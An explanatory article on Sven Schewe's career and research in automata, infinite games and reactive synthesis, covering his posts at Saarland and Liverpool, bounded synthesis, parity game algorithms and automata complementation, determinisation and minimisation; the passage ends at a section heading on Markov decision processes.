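# Sven Schewe: career and research, from the synthesis of reactive systems to learning from omega-regular objectives

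## Who is Sven Schewe, and what posts has he held?

Sven Schewe is a computer scientist and professor at the University of Liverpool. He works on automata and on games of infinite duration, and uses both to check computer systems against a formal specification or to construct systems from one. Most of the systems he studies are reactive systems, which run without end and keep responding to their environment. His examples include air traffic control, security protocols and the communication controllers in cars. He has also applied this work to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error.

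### Education and posts

Sven Schewe outlines his career on his personal web page, *Sven Schewe*. In 1997 he received a Diplom in computer science, a German degree comparable to a master's, from the University of the Federal Armed Forces Munich, with a minor in operations research and planning. He then worked as a systems engineer in the German Navy's Command and Control Systems Command, where he analysed and built safety-critical systems. His work ranged from writing specifications to quality assurance and project management. To complement this work, he studied mathematics at the FernUniversität in Hagen, a distance-learning university. He describes these studies as a treat to himself and completed them with a second Diplom in 2004.

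In the same year he joined the Reactive Systems Group at Saarland University, where he wrote his doctoral thesis, *Synthesis of distributed systems* (2008), under Bernd Finkbeiner. He passed the oral examination on 25 July 2008. By then he had taught several courses with Finkbeiner, including "Automata, Games, and Verification", which they taught twice.

Schewe moved to Liverpool in 2008. An undated announcement of a talk he gave at Oxford, Schewe's *Synthesis of Reactive Systems*, lists him as a Senior Lecturer. The talk probably took place shortly before August 2017, because he uses the announcement to advertise a coming postdoctoral job on parity games, and his research project on parity games began that month. He was a professor by 6 November 2019, when the Vice-Chancellor welcomed "Professor Sven Schewe" as a new member of the university's Senate, according to the minutes, the University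 of Liverpool's *Meeting of the Senate* (2019).

Schewe was a founding member and the first leader of Liverpool's Verification Group. Dominik Wojtczak, a frequent co-author, later led the group, which was then part of the department's Artificial Intelligence section, according to the University of Liverpool's *Verification Group*. Schewe headed that section until a restructuring in 2021, according to an earlier version of his page. He now heads Trustworthy Computing, an area that the University of Liverpool describes as covering cybersecurity, formal verification, privacy and system reliability. He also has a secondary affiliation with the group for algorithms, complexity theory and optimisation, and admits the department's postgraduate research students.

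His longest-running course is COMP524, "Safety and Dependability", which he has taught since 2008/09 to master's students and final-year undergraduates on an integrated master's degree. It covers safety-critical systems, security, formal requirements, and design and verification techniques, topics close to his work for the navy. He has not always taught it alone. Qiyi Tang, who became a lecturer at Liverpool in November 2022, lists the course for 2022–23 in *teaching services*. Schewe has also taught temporal logic and model checking in a 2009/10 course on reasoning about action and change, and he taught research methods with Wojtczak from 2014 to 2017.

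### Awards

The thesis won the GI Dissertation Award 2008 and the Dr. Eduard Martin Preis 2009. The first is for the best computer science dissertation in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. The German computer society, the Gesellschaft für Informatik (GI), gives it jointly with the Swiss and Austrian societies and the German chapter of the ACM, an international computing society. Some lists date the award to 2009 because the GI scheduled the ceremony for 30 September 2009, at its annual conference in Lübeck. According to the society's press release, *GI verleiht Innovations- und Dissertationspreis* (2009), Schewe won for settling the open question of which system architectures allow automatic synthesis at all. The Dr. Eduard Martin Preis is for outstanding theses in any discipline at Saarland University. According to Schewe's staff page, an association of friends of the university gives it.

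In 2010 he was one of 12 finalists for the Cor Baayen Award, a 5,000-euro prize that the European Research Consortium for Informatics and Mathematics (ERCIM) gives each year to a promising young researcher in computer science or applied mathematics. Andrea Esuli won the award that year.

### The arbiter: a specification in temporal logic

A simple example, the arbiter, introduces the ideas behind Schewe's research. An arbiter is a circuit or program that shares a resource, such as a communication bus, between two processes. Process 1 raises a request signal r1 when it needs the bus, and the arbiter eventually responds with a grant signal g1. The signals r2 and g2 do the same for process 2. An arbiter never terminates, so it has no final result to check, and its correctness depends on its whole run, an infinite sequence of steps that each record which of the four signals are on.

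Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for statements about such sequences. The computer scientist Amir Pnueli brought temporal logic into the specification of reactive systems. To the ordinary connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "if … then" (→), LTL adds operators that range over time:

- G φ ("always φ") holds at a step if φ holds at that step and at every later one.
- F φ ("eventually φ") holds at a step if φ holds at that step or at some later one.

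In this notation, which Khalimov, Jacobs and Bloem also use for a simple arbiter, "never two grants at once" becomes

G ¬(g1 ∧ g2)

and "the arbiter eventually grants every request" becomes

G(r → F g)

with one copy of the formula for r1 and g1 and another for r2 and g2. The complete specification is the conjunction of all three formulas.

An observer can tell that a run violates the mutual exclusion formula, G ¬(g1 ∧ g2), as soon as both grants are on at once, but can never catch a violation of the response formula, G(r → F g), because the grant may still come however long a request has waited. The University of Liverpool's *Verification and synthesis* calls properties like mutual exclusion ("nothing bad can happen") safety properties, and properties like the response formula liveness properties. The theory deals with infinite runs, and not just very long ones, because of liveness properties.

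The specification is also weaker than one might expect. In *Synthesis of Reactive Systems*, lecture notes with the same title as Schewe's Oxford talk, Finkbeiner draws a five-state machine that answers each request, then points out that a much simpler machine also satisfies the specification. The simpler machine ignores the requests and grants the bus to process 1 and process 2 in turn, forever. This is correct because none of the formulas requires a request to come before a grant. An engineer who wants to rule this machine out has to add another formula.

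### Automata on infinite words

Algorithms do not work on the formulas directly. They first translate them into automata. An automaton has finitely many states and moves from one to the next as it reads the run step by step. Since the run has no last step, the automaton cannot accept by stopping in a good state. A Büchi automaton, named after the Swiss logician J. Richard Büchi, instead marks some states as accepting, and accepts a run if it can visit accepting states infinitely often. (In an equivalent version the marks are on transitions.)

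Two states, "nothing open" and "waiting", are enough for G(r → F g). Only "nothing open" is accepting. The automaton moves from "nothing open" to "waiting" when it reads a request without a grant, and moves back when it reads a grant. Otherwise it stays where it is. If the arbiter eventually grants every request, the automaton returns to "nothing open" again and again and accepts the run. If the arbiter never grants some request, the automaton stays in "waiting" from then on and rejects the run.

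Omega-regular objectives are the goals on infinite runs that a finite automaton can check in this way (omega is the mathematical symbol for the infinite sequence 0, 1, 2, …). Every LTL formula expresses an omega-regular objective, but LTL cannot express all of them. For example, no LTL formula expresses the omega-regular objective "g1 is on at every second step, whatever happens in between".

The two-state automaton above is deterministic, because its current state and the signals it reads fix its next state. Deterministic Büchi automata cannot express some objectives, such as F G ¬r, "from some point on there are no more requests". A nondeterministic Büchi automaton can express it by guessing. It waits in its first state, guesses at some step that the last request has passed, and moves to an accepting state, where any further request makes that guess fail. It accepts the run if at least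 one way of guessing succeeds.

No deterministic Büchi automaton can recognise the same objective. Suppose one could. If we feed it steps without requests, it must eventually visit an accepting state, because a run that continues this way forever satisfies the objective. We then feed it one request, followed by steps without requests until it visits an accepting state again, and repeat this forever. The resulting run contains infinitely many requests, so the automaton should reject it, but it accepts because it visits accepting states infinitely often.

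Determinisation, the removal of all guesses, therefore needs a richer acceptance condition. The parity condition assigns a number to each state, and the automaton accepts if the highest number that occurs infinitely often is even. For F G ¬r, the automaton need only enter a state numbered 1 after each request and a state numbered 0 after each step without one. If requests keep coming, the highest recurring number is 1 and the automaton rejects; if they stop, it is 0 and the automaton accepts.

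Determinising this example takes few states, but determinisation can require many more in general. As Finkbeiner recounts, Safra showed in 1988 how to turn a nondeterministic Büchi automaton with n states into a deterministic automaton with 2^O(n log n) states, and Michel showed that this growth is optimal. Piterman later adapted the construction to produce parity automata.

### Verification, synthesis and games

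Verification checks whether a finished implementation satisfies its specification. For example, an arbiter might always give the bus to process 1 when both processes request it. A verification tool translates the negation of the specification into a Büchi automaton, runs it alongside the arbiter, and searches for a loop that passes through an accepting state. It finds one in which process 1 makes a request at every step and process 2 never gets the bus. The automaton can be nondeterministic, for instance in choosing which request will never be granted. The tool does not need to determinise it, because the search covers every possible choice.

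Synthesis derives an implementation from the specification alone, or establishes that none exists. The logician Alonzo Church posed the problem in 1957, and Büchi and Lawrence Landweber solved it in 1969 by treating it as an infinite game between the system and its environment. In each round, the system chooses its outputs (here, the grants) and the environment chooses the inputs (here, the requests). A deterministic automaton for the specification reads both choices and moves to its next state. The system wins if the automaton accepts the infinite sequence of choices.

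With a parity automaton, this is a parity game, which two players play on a finite graph with numbered positions. The system wins if the highest number seen infinitely often is even. One of the players always has a winning strategy, and the winner can choose each move by looking only at the current position. If the system wins, its strategy is the implementation, with at most as many states as the automaton. Otherwise, no implementation exists. For example, no arbiter can satisfy mutual exclusion together with G(r1 → g1) and G(r2 → g2), which require each grant "at once" instead of "eventually", because the environment can raise both requests in the same step.

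If the game is built on a nondeterministic automaton, the system may lose even though a correct implementation exists, because the environment can exploit the automaton's guesses. For example, if the objective is F G ¬r, the system must commit to the claim that the last request has passed. The environment can wait for that claim and then send another request. The classical approach therefore determinises the automaton.

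For a single process, synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete in the length of the LTL formula, according to *Reactive Synthesis*. In the worst case, the running time grows doubly exponentially, like 2 to the power of 2^n. Verifying an LTL formula needs only polynomial memory. One response is bounded synthesis, which Finkbeiner and Schewe describe in *Bounded Synthesis*. It searches only for implementations up to a given size and raises the limit step by step.

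### Chance and learning

In many applications, requests may arrive at random rather than from an opponent that exploits every weakness. A Markov decision process (MDP) models this with a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states. For the arbiter, the actions are the grants, and chance determines the requests. The task is to find a strategy that maximises the probability that the infinite run satisfies the objective. The University of Liverpool's *Automata and games* lists MDPs among Schewe's subjects, along with games and temporal model checking.

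If the transition probabilities are known, an algorithm can compute such a strategy. Model-free reinforcement learning is for cases where they are unknown. The agent tries out actions, receives a numerical reward after each step, and adjusts its estimate of each action's long-run reward without estimating the transition probabilities. A formula such as G(r → F g) does not provide a reward after each step, because its truth depends on the entire infinite run.

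## What did he do for his doctorate at Saarland University?

Schewe's thesis, *Synthesis of distributed systems*, extends the synthesis problem from a single program to several that run side by side, each with only a partial view of what happens. His supervisor, Finkbeiner, co-wrote the papers on two of its main results, information forks and bounded synthesis.

### When is distributed synthesis possible?

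Suppose an engineer splits the arbiter into two components that share a clock. Component 1 reads the request r1 and controls the grant g1, while component 2 reads r2 and controls g2. The specification stays the same, but solving a parity game is no longer enough, because the winning strategy may make g1 depend on r2, which component 1 cannot read.

In 1990 Pnueli and Rosner proved that synthesis is undecidable for two components that receive separate information from the environment, which means that no algorithm can determine, for every LTL specification, whether two such components can satisfy it. Some specifications can still be easy. For example, the arbiter that ignores all requests and grants the bus in turn can be split into two components, because each only has to count steps.

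Other researchers had found algorithms for particular architectures, such as pipelines, in which each component passes information only to the next. Finkbeiner and Schewe (2005), in *Uniform Distributed Synthesis*, replaced these separate results with a single criterion, the information fork. An architecture has an information fork if two components receive information from the environment, directly or through other components, and neither can fully work out what the other has received. They settled the question singled out in the dissertation award by proving that synthesis is decidable exactly when the architecture has no information fork.

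The split arbiter has a fork because component 1 cannot see r2 and component 2 cannot see r1. If both components receive both requests, the fork disappears. A pipeline has no fork either, since each component knows everything that the later ones can know. Forks are harder to spot by eye in other cases. A two-way ring of five components has a fork, for example, but one of four does not. Only components without a finished program count towards a fork, so an engineer can also remove the fork from the larger ring by fixing the program of one of the two components involved. Finkbeiner and Schewe give a test for forks that takes time proportional to n²·v for n components and v variables.

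Without a fork, the components can be ranked by how much information they have about the environment. The synthesis algorithm merges equally informed components and drops messages from less informed components to better informed ones, which can predict them. It then builds an automaton that accepts the correct joint strategies and eliminates the components one by one, starting with the best informed. Each elimination can make the automaton exponentially larger, so the worst-case running time gains another exponential with each component. Much of this growth is unavoidable. Rosner had shown that a formula about m components can require an implementation whose size is m-fold exponential in the formula's length.

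The proof for architectures with a fork uses Turing machines, simple abstract computers with an unlimited tape. For any Turing machine M, Finkbeiner and Schewe write a specification that the two components can satisfy exactly when M halts. After a start signal from the environment, each component must print the computation of M as a sequence of configurations, each giving the tape contents, head position and internal state. The specification also requires that if the components are printing two consecutive configurations at the same time, the next two they print must also be consecutive.

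The environment can delay the start of component 2 so that it prints each configuration while component 1 prints the next one. Component 1 cannot tell when this happens, so it has to print the true computation every time, and the same holds for component 2. The specification also requires both to print the halting symbol again and again, which they can do only if M halts. A synthesis algorithm for this architecture would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. Letting the components read each other's output does not help, because the specification can require them to encrypt it with keys from the environment.

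The theorem covers specifications that may mention any signal, including messages between components. If specifications may mention only the signals exchanged with the environment, synthesis is decidable for some architectures with a fork.

Finkbeiner and Schewe saw a practical use for the decidable cases in system maintenance, where engineers usually change only a few components at a time. Most programs are then already fixed, so a fork is unlikely. For the undecidable cases, they suggested procedures that find an implementation if one exists but may otherwise run forever. Bounded synthesis, which followed two years later, is such a procedure.

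### Parity games, ATL* and other environments

Synthesis algorithms solve parity games as one of their steps, so Schewe's thesis begins with these games. For a game with n positions labelled with c different numbers, he lowered the best known bound on the running time from about n^(c/2) to about n^(c/3). With six numbers, the bound drops from about n³ to about n².

His method, from *Solving Parity Games in Big Steps* (2007), speeds up a recursive algorithm by Robert McNaughton. A preprocessing step first finds every winning region below a chosen size, so the recursion can proceed in steps of at least that size and needs fewer calls. Choosing a larger size reduces the number of calls further but slows the preprocessing, and the best balance between the two gives the new bound. *Deciding Parity Games in Quasi-Polynomial Time* recounts Schewe's argument that c is much smaller than n in many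 applications, often exponentially so. That later paper replaced his bound with a much better one for large c.

The thesis also contains a second method for parity games, strategy improvement, which starts with any strategy and repeatedly improves some of its moves. Earlier versions chose the changes before evaluating their combined effect. Schewe's version, which he also published as *An Optimal Strategy Improvement Algorithm for Solving Parity and Payoff Games*, finds the best combination of local changes in each round.

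Schewe also studied ATL*, a temporal logic for statements about what a group of agents can force, such as "components 1 and 2 have a joint strategy that ensures F g1". He proved that determining whether an ATL* formula is satisfiable, that is, whether any system makes it true, is 2EXPTIME-complete, the same complexity as LTL synthesis for a single process. For the related alternating-time μ-calculus, the problem is EXPTIME-complete, one exponential lower.

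The thesis also covers environments that act at random and components without a common clock. Without a common clock, synthesis is decidable only if just one component is unknown. For systems that mix synchronous and asynchronous timing, synthesis is decidable if all unknown components belong to one synchronised group without a fork.

### Bounded synthesis: counting visits to rejecting states

Finkbeiner and Schewe introduced bounded synthesis at a conference in 2007. Classical synthesis algorithms allow for the largest implementation that a formula could require. Finkbeiner and Schewe doubted that implementations that large are worth considering, because they would probably violate other design limits, such as the available memory. Bounded synthesis therefore limits the implementation's size in advance.

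The method starts with the same automaton as verification, a nondeterministic Büchi automaton for the negation of the specification. Its size is at most exponential in the length of the formula. Finkbeiner and Schewe reinterpret it as a universal co-Büchi automaton, which follows every possible transition instead of guessing one. The marked states become rejecting states, and the automaton accepts if no path visits rejecting states infinitely often. This avoids determinisation, an idea that Finkbeiner and Schewe took from Kupferman and Vardi.

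Faymonville, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2017), in *Encodings of Bounded Synthesis*, give such an automaton for the arbiter. It has four states:

- q0 is the initial state. One copy always stays here and watches for new requests.
- q1 is for open requests by process 1. A copy enters after each r1, stays while g1 is off, and ends when g1 comes on.
- q2 does the same for r2 and g2.
- qe is the error state. A copy enters if both grants are on at once, and never leaves.

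All states except q0 are rejecting. The automaton is slightly stricter than the formula G(r → F g), because it counts only grants that come after the step of the request.

The implementation to check is the alternating arbiter. In state t0 it grants the bus to process 1 and moves to t1. In t1 it grants the bus to process 2 and moves back to t0.

Bounded synthesis shows that an implementation is correct by annotating it. The annotation gives each pair of an implementation state and an automaton state either a number or a blank, which marks pairs that cannot occur together. The number is the maximum count of rejecting states on any path to that pair. An annotation is valid if the initial pair has a number and every successor of a pair numbered k has a number of at least k, or greater than k if the successor's automaton state is rejecting.

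Faymonville and colleagues give this valid annotation for the alternating arbiter:

| | q0 | q1 | q2 | qe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t0 (grants g1) | 0 | 2 | 1 | blank |
| t1 (grants g2) | 0 | 1 | 2 | blank |

Suppose process 1 sends a request while the arbiter is in t0. The grant in that step does not count, so a copy of the automaton enters q1 as the arbiter moves to t1. q1 is the first rejecting state this copy visits, so the pair (t1, q1) has the number 1. In t1 the arbiter serves process 2, so the request remains open and the pair (t0, q1) has the number 2. The arbiter then turns on g1 and the copy ends. The error state stays blank because the arbiter never turns on both grants.

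An arbiter that always serves process 1 has no valid annotation. It has a single state t, and a request by process 2 leads to the pair (t, q2). This pair follows itself, so its number would have to be greater than itself.

The same argument shows that a finite implementation is correct exactly when it has a valid annotation. If the implementation is incorrect, some reachable loop passes through a rejecting state. The numbers would have to rise at least once along the loop, never fall, and still return to their starting value, which is impossible, so no valid annotation exists. If the implementation is correct, there is no such loop, so no path visits the same pair with a rejecting state twice. The count therefore never exceeds the number of such pairs, which is at most |T|·|F| for |T| implementation states and |F| rejecting states. For the alternating arbiter, this limit is 2·3 = 6, although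 numbers up to 2 are enough.

### The search for an implementation

Limiting the counts to c turns the requirement that something "eventually" happens into the safety property that no count may exceed c. A deterministic automaton can check this by storing the current highest count for each state of the universal automaton. Synthesis then becomes a safety game, which the system loses as soon as a count exceeds c. Such games are much simpler to solve than parity games.

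For the arbiter automaton above, the system loses the game with c = 1. The environment sends both requests at once, which raises the counts for q1 and q2 to 1. The system can grant only one of them in the next step, and the count for the other rises to 2. The system wins with c = 2 by alternating grants.

Finkbeiner and Schewe also describe a method that does not build the game. It encodes the whole search as a problem for a SAT solver, a program that looks for true/false values that make a logical formula true. The unknowns are the transitions of the implementation, its outputs and its annotation. For the arbiter, the constraints on each state t and each possible next state t′ include:

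- If (t, q0) has a number, t does not turn on both grants.
- If (t, q0) has a number and r1 is on, (t′, q1) has a greater number.
- If (t, q1) has a number and g1 is off, (t′, q1) has a number greater than that of (t, q1).

The constraints for process 2 are analogous, and a ban on double grants replaces the error state. If the solver finds values that satisfy the constraints, they describe a correct implementation. If it proves there are none, no implementation of that size exists, and the search continues with a higher limit. An arbiter whose grants depend only on its state needs more than one state, because with one it would give the same grants forever. With two states, the solver can find the alternating arbiter. For a fixed specification, the size of the formula grows only linearly with the limit on the number of states.

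In a distributed system, a component may see only some of the signals. The encoding therefore divides each state of the whole system into local states, one for each component. A component's outputs may depend only on its current local state, and its next local state may depend only on its current one and the signals it sees. In the split arbiter, component 1 must therefore react in the same way whether or not r2 is on. These constraints make the formula grow quadratically with the limits on the individual components, but the same method works for any architecture, with or without an information fork.

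For a single component, the search can also show that no implementation exists, because there is a limit on how large an implementation it must consider. If a universal automaton with n states accepts any implementation, it accepts one with at most n^(2n+2) states, times the number of possible input combinations. For the arbiter, with four automaton states and four combinations of requests, the bound is about 4.2 million states. The alternating arbiter needs two states, or eight if each state also records the latest requests, as the 2007 construction requires.

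Architectures with an information fork have no such computable limit, because one would make synthesis decidable. If no implementation exists, the search may go on forever. Finkbeiner and Schewe accept this because the running time depends on the size of the smallest implementation, which is usually far below the theoretical maximum. In their view, this makes synthesis comparable to verification, whose running time also depends on the size of the implementation. The comparison somewhat understates the difficulty of synthesis, because a verification tool receives the implementation, whereas the SAT solver has to find it, and SAT is NP-complete. In his thesis abstract, Schewe more precisely describes the complexity as *nondeterministic* quasilinear in the size of the smallest implementation, meaning nearly linear for a machine that could guess correctly.

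### What became of bounded synthesis

In the 2013 journal version, Finkbeiner and Schewe extended the method to asynchronous systems and to extra design constraints such as symmetry. They also tested it with an SMT solver, which can reason about integers directly, and solved many problems that researchers had considered intractable. Faymonville and colleagues note that the new encoding no longer requires states to record the latest inputs, which often makes implementations much smaller.

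The idea of limiting visits to rejecting states was more widely adopted than the limit on implementation size. Faymonville and colleagues write that most synthesis tools for full LTL used it at the time, including Unbeast and Acacia+. They also write that bounded synthesis did not scale as well as game-based synthesis, although game-based synthesis often produced needlessly large systems. They suspected that the encoding caused the poor scaling. The basic SAT version has separate variables for every combination of input signals, and the number of combinations doubles with each signal. They therefore tried quantified Boolean formulas (QBF), which can express a condition "for all inputs" without listing them. QBF clearly outperformed SAT in their tests, even though QBF problems are harder in theory.

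This encoding became part of BoSy, a tool from Finkbeiner's group. According to *BoSy* (Faymonville, Finkbeiner and Tentrup, 2017), the tool searches at the same time for an implementation and for a strategy with which the environment can defeat every implementation. For a single process, it can therefore recognise an impossible specification without trying every implementation size up to the theoretical maximum. The QBF encoding could also produce smaller circuits. For a load balancer with five clients, one QBF solver produced a circuit with 174 gates in 66 seconds, while a SAT solver produced one with 728 gates in 59 seconds. In 2016, BoSy won the LTL synthesis track of SYNTCOMP, the annual reactive synthesis competition, in the track's first year.

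Game-based tools have since taken the lead. Kretinsky, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2025) report in *SemML* that their tool won the competition's LTL realizability tracks, where tools only have to decide whether an implementation exists, after years of dominance by the tool Strix. Both tools translate the formula into an automaton and solve a game, and SemML uses machine learning to guide the search. In 2025 another game-based tool, ltlsynt, won by solving 1,297 of 1,586 problems, two more than SemML. *Towards the Usage of Window Counting Constraints* (2025) still lists limiting the size of the implementation, as bounded synthesis does, among three main approaches to synthesis.

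Finkbeiner's group has meanwhile tried a different way of searching, using large language models trained to reason at length. In *Natural Synthesis* (2026), Schmitt, Cosler and colleagues gave these models the 2025 competition problems. The model writes a circuit in Verilog, a hardware description language, and a verification tool checks it against the specification. If the circuit is wrong, the tool returns a run that violates the specification, and the model tries again. For a specification it classifies as impossible, the model instead writes a strategy for the environment, which the tool also checks. GPT-5.5 solved 1,392 problems at the first attempt and 1,467 after two rounds of corrections, 170 more than ltlsynt. The comparison does not account for differences in computing resources, since the competition tools had 60 minutes and 160 GB of memory for each problem, while the language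 models ran at their highest reasoning settings.

Like bounded synthesis, this method generates an implementation and relies on a separate check for correctness. However, a language model may miss an implementation that exists, whereas if the SAT solver in bounded synthesis finds no solution, there is no implementation of that size.

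## What has he worked on at Liverpool, and with whom?

Bounded synthesis avoids determinisation, but the standard methods for parity games and MDPs still need it. In his first years at Liverpool, Schewe worked out the inherent complexity of determinisation and two related operations on Büchi automata. He also worked on parity games and probabilistic systems, and later on testing neural networks.

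### Complementing, determinising and minimising automata

A nondeterministic automaton on finite words is easy to make deterministic. The new automaton tracks the set of all states the old one could be in, and accepts if this set contains an accepting state at the end. If the old automaton has n states, this subset construction needs at most 2^n.

Tracking the set of possible states fails on infinite words. In the guessing automaton for F G ¬r, w is the waiting state and q is the accepting state. If a request comes at every second step, the set of possible states alternates between {w} and {w, q}. The set contains q infinitely often, but every guess fails at the next request.

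Complementing an automaton means building one that accepts exactly the runs that the original rejects. Verification tools use this to check whether one automaton accepts every run that another accepts. Schewe (2009), in *Büchi complementation made tight*, recounts how researchers lowered the cost for an automaton with n states:

| Construction | States of the complement |
|---|---|
| Büchi, 1962 | 2^(2^O(n)) |
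| First singly exponential methods, 1980s | 2^O(n²) |
| Safra, 1988 | n^O(n) |
| Kupferman and Vardi, 2001 | about (6n)^n |
| Friedgut, Kupferman and Vardi, 2006 | about (0.96n)^n |

Yan had proved that some automata need about (0.76n)^n states, but the best method could still produce about 1.26^n times as many. Schewe reduced this factor to at most order n².

His construction, like Kupferman and Vardi's, assigns ranks to the states that the original automaton could be in. Ranks never rise along a sequence of guesses, and accepting states get only even ranks. If no sequence of guesses stays at an even rank forever, each one settles at an odd rank and reaches no more accepting states, so the original automaton rejects. The complement automaton guesses the ranks and checks these conditions. Schewe's version checks the even ranks one at a time, in rotation, instead of all at once as earlier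 versions did, so it has less information to store. *Reducing (to) the Ranks* (2020) further improves this construction.

*Tighter Bounds for the Determinisation of Büchi Automata* (Schewe, 2009) simplifies Safra's construction. The states of the deterministic automaton are trees whose nodes carry sets of the Büchi automaton's states. The root holds all the states that the Büchi automaton could be in, and the children of a node hold those that it can reach through an accepting state. Once the children together cover their parent's set, the construction records a success for the parent and deletes its descendants. The Büchi automaton accepts a word exactly when some node eventually stays in place forever and succeeds infinitely often. Schewe found that the names Safra gave to the nodes were unnecessary.

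Without names, about (1.65n)^n trees are enough. The resulting automaton has a Rabin condition, which is a list of pairs of "good" and "bad" sets of transitions. It accepts if, for some pair, good transitions occur infinitely often and bad ones only finitely often. If the condition is on states instead, the bound is about (2.66n)^n. For a parity automaton, the bound is of order (n!)², compared with n^n·n! in Piterman's analysis. Schewe notes that Liu and Wang had independently found a similar parity bound in older, unpublished work.

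The first of these bounds cannot be improved. In *A Tight Lower Bound for Determinization of Transition Labeled Büchi Automata*, Colcombet and Zdanowski (2009) proved a lower bound that matches the number of trees exactly. Schewe's doctoral student Thomas Varghese extended the constructions to other acceptance conditions in his thesis, *Parity and Generalised Büchi Automata*. For determinisation to parity automata, his upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of at most 1.5.

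Minimising a deterministic automaton means finding the smallest one that accepts the same runs. This is easy for finite words, but Schewe proved in *Minimisation of Deterministic Parity and Büchi Automata* (2010) that it is NP-complete for deterministic Büchi, co-Büchi and parity automata. His proof starts with a graph and a token that either stays at a vertex or moves along an edge. The automaton must accept if the token keeps moving forever and reject if it settles somewhere. The input can also contain a stop symbol, after which it must repeat the token's last position.

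For each of the n vertices, the automaton needs a rejecting state for a token that settles there and another state for the stop symbol, or 2n states in total. If the token moves back and forth along one edge forever, the automaton must keep visiting accepting states, so at least one end of every edge needs an extra, accepting state. The vertices with an extra state therefore form a vertex cover, a set that touches every edge. If the smallest vertex cover has k vertices, the smallest automaton has 2n + k states. For three vertices in a row, the middle one touches both edges, so the automaton needs 2·3 + 1 = 7 states. Minimising the automaton would find the smallest vertex cover, which is an NP-complete problem.

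The same paper also describes a partial reduction that takes less computation. It treats the automaton as one on finite words and lets the smaller version's answers differ from the original's finitely many times in any run, which does not affect what happens infinitely often.

*Transition-based vs stated-based acceptance for automata over infinite words* (2025) points out that the hardness proof depends on marking states as accepting. If the marks are on transitions, the automaton can mark the token's moves and needs no extra states. In 2019 Abu Radi and Kupferman found an efficient algorithm for minimising good-for-games co-Büchi automata with marks on transitions. A good-for-games automaton may guess, but it can always guess correctly from what it has read so far. Schewe then showed in *Minimising Good-for-Games automata is NP complete* (2020) that the problem is NP-complete when the marks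 are on states. The complexity of minimising deterministic co-Büchi automata with marks on transitions stayed open until *Characterizing the Polynomial-Time Minimizable ω-Automata* (2025) proved the problem NP-hard.

### Learning automata and resolving guesses

Minimisation also affects how easily an algorithm can learn an automaton from examples. In a framework by Dana Angluin, a learner asks a teacher whether the target accepts a given word and whether a proposed automaton is correct. The method relies on a unique smallest automaton for the learner to find. One exists for weak deterministic Büchi automata, in which the states in any loop are either all accepting or all rejecting.

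*Efficient Learning of Weak Deterministic Büchi Automata* (2025), by Alluwaym, Li, Schewe and Qiyi Tang, reduces the number of questions needed to learn such an automaton. For a target with n states, the earlier algorithm needed up to the order of n⁵ questions about words and n² about automata. The new one needs on the order of n² questions about words and at most n about automata. For each state, it stores a word that leads back to that state, so one question about repeating this word forever shows whether the state is accepting. Each wrong automaton it proposes then leads to at least one new state.

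Tang and Patrick Totzke also work with Schewe on good-for-games automata in Games for Good, which Totzke leads. The project runs from March 2024 to February 2027 and is funded by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funding body. In *Resolving Nondeterminism by Chance* (2025), the three and their co-authors studied strategies that make an automaton's choices at random and need only succeed with a minimum probability. They proved that no algorithm can decide in general whether a given automaton has such a strategy, even for finite words.

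### Parity games

In his doctoral work, Schewe showed that parity games with n positions and c numbers can be solved in about n^(c/3) time. This bound was among the best until 2017, when Cristian Calude, Sanjay Jain, Bakhadyr Khoussainov, Wei Li and Frank Stephan found an algorithm that takes about n^(log₂ c + 6) time. Their bound is quasi-polynomial, as its exponent grows only logarithmically with c. It lowers the exponent from about 20 to about 12 for games with 60 numbers, but Schewe's bound of about n² is still better for games with six.

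Their algorithm keeps a short summary of the play so far. It looks for a chain of visited positions in which the highest number between each position and the next is even. A chain of more than n positions must repeat a position, and the play between the two visits is a loop in the system's favour. An opponent with a winning strategy that depends only on the current position never allows such a loop.

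The summary has about log₂ n slots, for chains of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each slot holds one of the c numbers or a blank, not the chain itself. Short chains combine into longer ones, much as a binary counter carries a digit. There are only about n^(log₂ c) possible summaries. If the game keeps track of the summary, the system wins as soon as it fills the last slot, which is a much simpler condition than the parity condition.

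Building this larger game takes a lot of memory. John Fearnley, Sanjay Jain, Schewe, Frank Stephan and Dominik Wojtczak avoided this in *An ordered approach to solving parity games* (2017). Their algorithm stores a single summary for each position of the original game and repeatedly improves these summaries, working backwards along the moves, until nothing changes. It needs memory almost proportional to the size of the game. They made this possible by giving the opponent extra options that do not affect who wins but make the opponent's best move easy to identify. They also wrote the first implementation of a quasi-polynomial algorithm and tested it on small games.

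Marcin Jurdziński and Ranko Lazić at Warwick found another algorithm with similar time and memory bounds in the same year. The two groups worked together on an EPSRC project, Solving Parity Games in Theory and Practice (2017–2021), which Schewe led with Fearnley and Wojtczak at Liverpool. Daniele Dell'Erba also worked on it. In 2022 Dell'Erba and Schewe published a version of Calude and colleagues' approach that needs fewer different summaries than any earlier method.

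The fastest algorithms in practice are often recursive, but they can take exponential time in the worst case. In 2019 Paweł Parys made the classic recursive algorithm quasi-polynomial by having most recursive calls look only for small winning regions. Karoliina Lehtinen, Schewe and Wojtczak soon improved its running time to match that of the best methods. *Priority Promotion with Parysian flair* (2025), by Schewe, Dell'Erba, Wojtczak and others, combines Parys's running-time guarantee with priority promotion, a leading method for large games in practice.

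All the early quasi-polynomial algorithms rely, explicitly or implicitly, on universal trees, which contain every ordered tree up to a given size. Researchers proved in 2019 that such trees cannot have polynomial size, which limits all these algorithms. A later EPSRC project (2023–2024), which Schewe calls Under the Branches of Universal Trees, funded further work on infinite games with Dell'Erba, Totzke and Wojtczak. *An Objective Improvement Approach to Solving Discounted Payoff Games* (2023) presents a method that does not use these trees. The method turns a game into a set of inequalities and treats both players symmetrically, whereas strategy improvement favours one of them.

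### Small systems: the work with Doron Peled

Doron Peled of Bar-Ilan University has worked with Schewe on synthesis since 2010, when the Royal Society funded their joint study of monitors that control a distributed system while restricting it as little as possible. In *Synthesis of Succinct Systems* (2012), Fearnley, Peled and Schewe asked whether synthesis has to produce huge systems. Theorists usually measure a system's size by its number of states, but a short program can have exponentially many. The three studied specifications in CTL, a temporal logic for branching futures, and showed that small programs always suffice if and only if PSPACE = EXPTIME. That equality would mean that polynomial memory can solve every problem that exponential time can, which most researchers doubt.

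### Markov decision processes and Markov games

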